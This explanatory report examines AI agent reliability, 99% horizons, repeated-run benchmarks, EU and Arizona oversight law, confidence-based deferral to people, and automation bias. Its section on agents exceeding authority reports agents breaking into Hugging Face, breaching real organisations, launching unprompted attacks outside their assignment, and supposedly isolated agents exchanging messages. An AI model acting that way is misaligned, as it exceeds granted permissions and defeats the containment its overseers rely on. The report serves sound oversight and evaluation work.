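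OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' own tasks can be used to test, without fitting a curve, whether agents fail at a constant rate. If they do, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In October 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which implies about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours. The actual rate was 35%. In March, they succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks, which implies 5% for the longer ones, and the actual rate was 13%.

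In both months, the agents did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Differences between tasks could explain this. If agents do well on some tasks at any length and almost always fail others, even short ones, the average success rate falls steeply at first as tasks get longer and then levels off, even if each task has its own constant failure rate. The researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate may also contribute. Ord's formula still usefully shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, but it probably overestimates how often agents succeed at short tasks.

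### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Estimates of the longest task an AI system can complete 99% of the time depend more on the choice of formula than on the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, assuming a constant rate of failure gives about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. Neither estimate is reliable enough for a hospital to base decisions on.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's original work on time horizons, has doubts even about the 80% figures. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately. As a result, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa thinks a 99% horizon is out of reach with present tests, for these reasons:

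- METR would need about 300 tasks in each band of task length. Its whole set contains 228.
- The tasks would have to be very diverse. Otherwise they might not include the particular kind of task that trips the agent up in real use.
- Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

A statistical rule of thumb helps explain the first requirement. An agent that passes 300 varied tasks without a failure probably has a true failure rate below 1%. By the same rule, it takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure to support a claim of a 99.9% success rate, and about 300,000 for 99.999%.

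*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their research, suggests that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. In a hospital where an agent made 10,000 decisions a month, 99% accuracy would mean 100 wrong decisions a month, 99.9% would mean ten, and 99.999% would mean one every ten months. No benchmark of complex tasks is nearly large enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99.999%, so that evidence would have to come from records of actual use.

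### Reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. They took their categories from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

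The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several pieces of information. The other set, from τ-bench, consists of airline customer-service requests in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, then did more runs under altered conditions.

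| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared results, actions and costs across the five runs | Agents that can do a task often fail to repeat it. They choose similar actions each time, but in a different order. |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents cope with failed tools and new formats. Rewording still causes trouble for many. |
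| Predictability | Asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Stated confidence now matches average success better. On GAIA, agents have not become better at telling which answers are wrong. |
| Safety | Had an AI model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. |

The result on rewording is surprising because a failed web search seems like a bigger obstacle than a paraphrase. The researchers think a narrow task, such as changing a booking, leaves little room for misunderstanding, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run an entirely different search. Much office work is probably open to the same kind of misreading.

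The finding on predictability involves two abilities that are easy to confuse. Calibration means that an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination means that it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate. Calibration has improved across recent models, but any scheme in which an agent refers doubtful cases to a person depends on discrimination.

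The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On its companion website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1 in overall reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

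The evidence supports a lag, but the two sets of numbers make it look larger than it is. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. Even poor agents do well on parts of it. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for giving the same outcome each time, nearly as much as the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, largely because it fails so regularly. The worst agent already has an overall score of 0.69, which leaves little room for a dramatic rise. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 removes more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score, while going from 16.7% to 80.0% accuracy removes three quarters.

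The researchers also corrected the consistency score. In the February preprint, a mistake in the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so even four successes out of five scored zero. The corrected score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and four out of five now earns 0.36. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75% in the preprint and now range from 55% to 87%, so the February figures understate how consistent the agents were. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers during the test, partly by visiting websites that host copies of them, and has closed the gaps it found.

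In their post, Rabanser and colleagues list reasons to doubt their conclusion. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. Reliability could also be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if it is improving slowly relative to accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect progress to follow that line, because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That seems reasonable, since engineers in other fields have found the same, but the study's data cannot test it because no agent was accurate enough.

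The tests have other limits. The researchers used only one software setup for each benchmark and turned off the randomness in word choice for models that allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. The tests also did not include the newest models of autumn 2026.

### Why the same task fails on another run

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of inconsistency in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, one agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

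The team examined three possible sources of failure: chance, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan an agent adopts. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed in all three runs, with one change at a time. "Claude" is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plans in the last row build on the clearer instructions in the third row.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
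| Original tasks | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clearer instructions and two rounds of refining the plan | 65% | 66% | 42% |

Randomness in the models' choice of words accounted for less of the unreliability than one might expect. Removing it, which was possible for three weaker models, helped two of them and hurt the third. All three still failed when tasks were repeated, perhaps because tiny differences on the screen can make an agent take different steps. Cosmetic changes to the screen made Claude significantly less reliable, while the smaller drop for GPT-5 could have been noise.

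Clearer instructions made more difference. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, an agent may pick the intended one in one run and a different one in the next. GPT-5 did slightly better in one attempt with clearer instructions than with up to five retries and no explanation. For planning, the team had agents draw lessons from earlier runs and reuse them. This helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi, but Claude became less reliable after the first round and had only roughly recovered after the second.

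These remedies depend on information that an unattended agent would not have. The team used the scoring program to help write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user who explained what was wrong also had access to the evaluation. The plans relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded. An office could supply some of this by writing better instructions once and reusing them for a routine job. But Claude and Kimi got their best results when the simulated user saw that the agent had failed and told it why, which is hard to call independent work.

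### Repeated runs on the newest models

The models in both studies are now behind the leading ones. Two larger tests include newer models and enough runs to show whether a model's successes repeat. Huang and colleagues ran each of their audit tasks eight times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of business workflows with 20 runs of each task. The last column gives the result an agent would get if it had the same chance of success on every task and run, as agent B does.

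| Test and model | Average success | Success on every run | If every run were an equal gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, 8 runs: Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Audit, 8 runs: Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Business workflows, 20 runs: Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| Business workflows, 20 runs: GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% | under 0.1% |

On the business workflows, both models behaved much more like agent A than agent B. The audit results lie between the two patterns, with Claude Fable 5.1 slightly nearer to agent B. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on about 48% of the business workflows, never on about 21%, and sometimes on the remaining third or so. A company could reasonably hand over the first group and keep the second. The workflows with mixed results make unattended use difficult, because such a workflow can pass several trials before it fails. Even 20 successful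 runs don't prove that an agent will always succeed, since an agent with a 2% failure rate has about a two-in-three chance of completing 20 runs without an error.

A buyer who ranks models by average success can also choose the wrong one. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the business workflows by average success but second by success on all 20 runs. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can check several attempts would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

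Smaller differences appear in some other tests:

- In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), one agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of problems at least once in three runs and 77.1% in all three.
- *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of work inside a game-building program, reports a drop of about 31 percentage points between success at least once in five runs and success in all five.
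- On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 42% at least once in three runs and 35% every time. The narrow gap is little comfort, since most of the tasks failed on all three.
- *ChiProgramBench* (2026) ran 18 circuit-design tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on five of them, or on seven with guidance about what the circuit should do, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on six either way.

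*APIFlow-Bench* provides the best evidence against a general reliability problem. Across 467 tasks, the leading models' rate of success on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while the gap for a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, was 26.3 points. The result is encouraging because the tasks are the kind of structured office work that companies most want to automate. The small model's large gap conflicts with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that their score counts a model as consistent even if it fails a task every time.

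A gap of two points in one test and 25 in another means that a buyer cannot look up an agent's reliability in a table. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks treat reliability as a claim about one installation, including its model, tools, permissions and controls. Under this scheme, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement cannot get a reliability profile, however good its average is, and a new model or an added tool can void an existing profile. A hospital that adopted the same rule would have to repeat at least some of its tests whenever the supplier updated the model, which in 2026 could mean every few months.

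## How a decision is sent to a person

Even the strongest agents fail unpredictably on some tasks, so the claim about 2030 depends on getting the right decisions to a person. A decision can reach a person in three ways: a law can reserve it for a person, an organisation can require approval for that kind of action, or the system can refer it when unsure. Laws and approval rules apply whether or not the system detects a problem, but they cover whole categories of decisions, including many that don't need a person. Referral based on uncertainty can send people far fewer cases, but it works only if the system's confidence reliably predicts its errors.

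### Decisions the law reserves

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended in July 2026. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

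Article 14 of the Act requires that someone can intervene in a high-risk system's operation, but it does not generally require a person to review or approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person on the loop could be enough for some high-risk systems. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

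A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act lists the high-risk uses in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. All four of the annex's education entries and several of its health entries matter for the claim about 2030. The table gives examples from two European Commission pages, *Education and vocational training* and *Essential Services*.

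| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Assessing applicants and recommending whom to admit | Answering general questions about how to apply |
| Grading | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Averaging marks that teachers have already given |
| Course level | Recommending a student's level to the school | Suggesting courses to the student |
| Cheating | Monitoring students during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
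| Emergencies | Ranking calls or patients by urgency | Transcribing a call |
| Public health benefits | Assessing whether a person is eligible | Summarising medical reports that an official must still check |
| Health insurance | Assessing a person's risk or setting the premium | Deciding whether a claim is valid |

The Act covers medical devices as regulated products if they need an independent assessment before sale, as diagnostic software usually does. The annex does not mention a freight company's choice of carrier. Driverless vehicles and automated prescribing need permits under separate rules.

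A company cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It has to show that the system does a limited job, such as organising application files, and does not profile people. Under the draft, linked agents also count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A general-purpose agent can count as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

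None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in the annex from August 2026, and to regulated products a year later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the dates moved because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

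Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. In the first half of 2030, a public hospital could therefore still lawfully use an older system that does not meet Article 14. That may be less likely for agents, because a supplier that replaces the underlying model every few months will find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

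Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

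The word "solely" seems to give companies a reason to employ someone who approves everything. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this by saying that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract, so having a person at the end of the process does not necessarily make it lawful.

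The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, is narrower than the European laws but more specific about what the person must do. Before a health insurer rejects a claim or refuses to authorise a treatment in advance on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Approvals need no such review, so the insurer can automate them while a doctor checks the decisions that could wrongly deprive a patient of care.

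Arizona's final law does not mention AI. An earlier version would have barred AI from denying any claim that called for medical judgement, including claims about experimental treatments. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) says the law stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker on denials. That is a fair description for denials based on medical necessity, but an AI system may still prepare the file and recommend the denial, and the law sets no minimum time for the review.

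Reviewers may not have time to examine every recommendation closely. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that an AI-assisted system at a large insurer may produce thousands of recommendations a day, and that reviewers study the complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch. Her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, so it is weak evidence of how common this practice is. Approving denials in batches would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of individual review.

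The two legal systems also differ on which insurance decisions need special protection. In Arizona, only a doctor may deny certain claims, while the Commission excludes the handling of health insurance claims from its high-risk category for insurance. A private insurer in Europe might therefore not have to provide human oversight under Article 14 when an AI system assesses claims, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

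### Actions that always need approval

Most of an agent's decisions fall outside these laws. Organisations can add their own rules, such as requiring a person to approve every payment, prescription or deletion of records. The software that connects the model to its tools can enforce such a rule by holding each such request until a person approves it. The model does not have to classify the decision as critical, so the rule still works when the model makes an error with high confidence.

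Hsu and colleagues propose that banks sort an agent's actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading records and doing calculations rank lowest. A draft or recommendation is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a released payment is irreversible. The highest classes include changing access permissions and creating further agents, because these can increase the system's capabilities. On this ranking alone, an agent that reads records without supervision is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

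A hospital would have to adapt the list. The draft counts a case note as reversible, which is reasonable for a bank, but a wrong entry about a patient's allergies could cause serious harm before anyone corrects it. An action is harder to reverse when someone else will soon act on it.

Rules about types of action also ignore circumstances. A rule that lets an agent book freight without approval would apply even when a clinic is about to run out of dialysis fluid. A condition about stock levels would fix this, but somebody has to think of it in advance. If a rule requires approval only for payments above $500, an agent could make ten payments of $400 without approval. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues include limits on the size and pace of transactions in their list of controls.

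Several agents working together can also do something that none of them has permission to do alone. For example, one may retrieve the data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues recommend testing such a group as a single system. They have not yet shown that banks using their framework have fewer accidents.

The draft also judges an approval rule by how people apply it. If staff are supposed to approve every material action but the logs show that they accept everything almost automatically, the draft places the agent one level higher on its autonomy scale. At that level, an agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. An organisation can therefore move up a level without changing any settings.

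Some companies plan to loosen their approval rules. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant says that people must sign off on transactions its internal agents initiate, based on criteria such as regulation and ethics. As its trust in the agents grows, Cognizant is letting them decide more on their own, sometimes with a second agent picking out the transactions a person must see. The second agent may catch mistakes the first one missed, but if both run on the same model, they may misread a document in the same way.

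### Referral when the system is unsure

A system that can identify its doubtful answers can refer those cases to a person and handle the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the idea goes back to 1950s work on machines that read printed characters. The system gives each case a confidence score, and people review the cases that score below a chosen cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the system handles more cases but usually makes more errors.

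Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. The invented figures below show what might happen as people review more of the cases where the system is least confident.

| Cases the system handles alone | Errors among them | Error rate among them | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 800 | 12 | 1.5% | about 20 |
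| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | about 12 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases the system handles. The confidence scores are useful here because the 200 least confident cases contain 38 of the 50 errors. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be flat, and the 800 cases left to the system would contain about 40 errors instead of 12.

The first 200 reviews remove about 30 errors, the next 300 remove about eight, and the last 500 remove fewer than two. Ten errors remain even if people review everything, because the reviewers miss one error in five.

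Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the method to image recognition in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system answered for only about 60% of the images, which let them guarantee with 99.9% confidence that its error rate on those images was at most 2%. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the system's five best guesses. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the ones the researchers used to set the cut-off, so a hospital that bought a new scanner might have to set the cut-off again.

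Selective prediction refers cases based only on how unsure the system is, but the usefulness of a referral also depends on the person who receives it. If a scan is so unclear that doctors do no better than the system, sending it to them achieves little. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed this with an approach called learning to defer. During training, the system takes account of how well the human decision-maker does on different kinds of case. It can then keep a difficult case if people usually do worse than the system on it, and refer an easier-looking one if they do better.

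The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic system and does not look at the scans itself. The researchers gave it the diagnostic system's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It learned at which scores the clinicians were more likely than the system to be right.

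On breast-screening data from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two clinicians read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers than that process and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Results for tuberculosis were less consistent. False positives fell by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

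These results came from past records, so the clinicians had read the scans as part of their normal work. They might do better or worse if the software sent them only the cases it had selected, especially if they knew why it had selected them. CoDoC also made only one decision per patient, which could be checked against a true diagnosis. An agent makes many decisions that depend on one another, and organisations rarely record which of them were right.

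*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, adapted the idea to language models. A model listed the next actions a robot might take, and a statistical method removed the unlikely ones, using a cutoff set from earlier examples to reach a chosen success rate. If more than one action remained, the robot asked a person. If it was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there was a metal bowl and a plastic one, it could ask which to use. As with the image classifier, the success rate is guaranteed only if new tasks resemble the earlier examples, which is hard to ensure for an agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox.

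Agents in ordinary use also ask for help without any such guarantee. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that its programming agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more often as tasks became more complex. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent asked at the right moments. Repeated tests on one major benchmark have found little improvement in agents' ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

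### When a review is worth its cost

A system that estimates well the probability *p* that a decision is wrong still needs a cut-off for sending decisions to a person. The right cut-off depends on the cost of an error (*L*), the cost of a review (*R*) and the share of errors the reviewer catches (*c*).

If the system acts alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If a person reviews the decision, the organisation pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Review is the cheaper choice when

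*R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*

The system should refer a decision to a person when the probability of error, multiplied by the cost of the error and the share of errors that reviewers catch, exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs $10,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, the system should refer any decision whose chance of error is above 20 / (10,000 × 0.7), or about 0.3%.

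An agent that is right 99% of the time should still refer every decision to a person if it cannot tell which ones are likely to be wrong. For example, over 10,000 decisions, acting alone would lead to about 100 errors costing $1 million. Reviewing every decision would cost $200,000 and leave about 30 errors costing $300,000. The reviews would halve the total cost, but the agent would no longer decide anything on its own.

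For an error that costs only $100, the cut-off rises to about 29%, and the same agent can work alone. The dialysis booking could fall on either side of the cut-off, depending on the clinic's stock. An agent therefore needs a reasonable estimate of both the stakes and its own chance of error. Some harms, such as a fatal dose, have no agreed price, and for these an organisation may prefer to require approval whatever the calculation shows.

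The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they did so for one correct decision in 1,000, and each of these errors also cost $10,000, the cut-off would rise from about 0.3% to about 0.4%. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although the rate may fall when reviewers have too many cases. An organisation has to measure the catch rate, because a guess of 70% could be very inaccurate.

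### When the calculation fails

Suppose an agent reports a 0.1% chance of error on each of 1,000 decisions, but 2% of the decisions are wrong. The reported chance is below the 0.3% cut-off, so none go to a person, and the 20 errors cost $200,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost $20,000 and left about six errors, for a total cost of $80,000. The formula gives the wrong answer because the agent underestimates its chance of error.

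An organisation can use past results to correct the agent's scores, but very low error rates are hard to verify. A statistical rule of thumb requires 300 successes to support a claim of 99% reliability. By the same rule, it would take about 1,000 decisions without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.3%. A new model could make those results obsolete before the organisation had collected them. Correcting the scores also does not make the agent better at telling which decisions it is likely to get wrong, so an agent that gives every decision the same score would send them all to a person.

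Small risks can add up over several steps, even when the agent estimates each one correctly. Imagine a 20-step task in which each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 error. No step reaches the cut-off, so the agent never asks for help, but the chance of at least one error is about 2%. A $20 review of the finished task that catches 70% of errors would prevent about $139 in losses on average. The agent should therefore compare the cut-off with the chance that the whole result is wrong, not with its confidence in the latest step.

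A review at the end may still come too late to catch an earlier error. Suppose an agent prepares a child's prescription and records a weight of 70 pounds as 70 kilograms. It calculates the dose correctly from the recorded weight, so the dose is more than twice what it should be, and sends the prescription to a doctor for approval. If the doctor sees only the dose and the recorded weight, they will match. The doctor might catch 70% of errors in general but almost none of this kind, because the evidence is in a document that the agent read several steps earlier.

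An early step can also determine which cases a person examines. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefits. An official decides whether a flagged claim is fraudulent, but the Commission still treats the system as high-risk because flagging can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Errors are harder to notice when a system fails to flag a serious case. If a system that ranks emergency calls classes an urgent call as minor, the caller waits, and the call-taker may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

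Better records make some of these errors easier to find. Knight recommends that insurers keep the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision, so that a reviewer can see what the system relied on. In the prescription example, a link to the original note about the child's weight would be more useful than the agent's reported confidence of 99.9%. Checking a sample of the cases the system did not send to a person would also reveal errors that no threshold had caught.

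### Agents that exceed their authority

Approval rules and confidence thresholds depend on an agent staying within the limits people have set. Some agents exceeded those limits in 2026. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which Claude models breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had configured wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

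These incidents happened while companies were testing their agents' hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority while booking freight. But ordinary deployments can have the same problem. Hsu and colleagues warn that agents' actions sometimes go beyond what people intended, and that the teams deploying agents do not always fully measure what those agents can access.

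More capable models are not necessarily better at staying within limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model carried out an unprompted attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version of Astra has safeguards that the test left out, so customers should not expect a rate of 29.2%.

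OpenAI later withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this reason. It cancelled a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This policy is cautious, but a hospital or freight company choosing an agent would need to know how often the model exceeds its permissions with those safeguards in place.

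A confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of failure, because an agent can be highly confident that an unauthorised action will succeed. An approval rule protects people only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms for building agents make forbidden actions unavailable in software, instead of relying on a policy against them. An organisation also has to test whether its technical limits work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files.

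## How well people catch the machine's errors

A person who receives a decision still has to notice whether it is wrong. In experiments, people with an AI system's help usually do better than people without it, but on average they do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists. The volume of work to review adds to the problem. At one software company where AI roughly doubled output per engineer, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half.

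### One review from start to finish

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer, and the doctor has to decide whether to overrule the tool.

She is better placed than many reviewers because she has the scan and the patient in front of her. An insurance reviewer gets a suggested action and a confidence score, and has to look up the rest. A reviewer with 300 recommendations to clear in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and opening the original record may take longer than that.

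An independent check is also not always available. The surest way to resolve the disagreement about the nodule is a biopsy, which the doctor would like to spare her patient.

Doctors may also agree with the tool because overruling it is harder, even when they are fairly sure it is wrong. A doctor who accepts the flag may send the patient for unnecessary and possibly harmful care, but nobody is likely to ask her why. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. She has also exposed the patient to harm if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

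Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen consider necessary for an effective check. The reviewer must know the system, have the time to assess its output and the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Giving reviewers enough time is an ongoing expense, whereas a law can grant them authority fairly easily.

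### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, can lead someone to act on a wrong suggestion or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If a system is right 95% of the time, checking it usually turns up nothing, so a busy person learns to check less.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

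| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. It more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group misrated over half of the images with a bad suggestion. A wrong rating may be only one step off, so these are not all missed cancers. The planted error rate of 30% was much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, although frequent errors should, if anything, have made the radiologists more suspicious.

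*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without help. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The result of a 20-step task is much harder to verify than a single scan, so people may defer to agents even more.

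Not every study finds that doctors follow the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers conclude that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. But the result does not show that the doctors would have caught its errors, since doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same notes.

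### People and AI compared with either one alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To combine scores measured in different units, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative *g* means the combination did worse.

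| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, for tasks where people chose between options | −0.27 |
| Same, for tasks where people created something | +0.19 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

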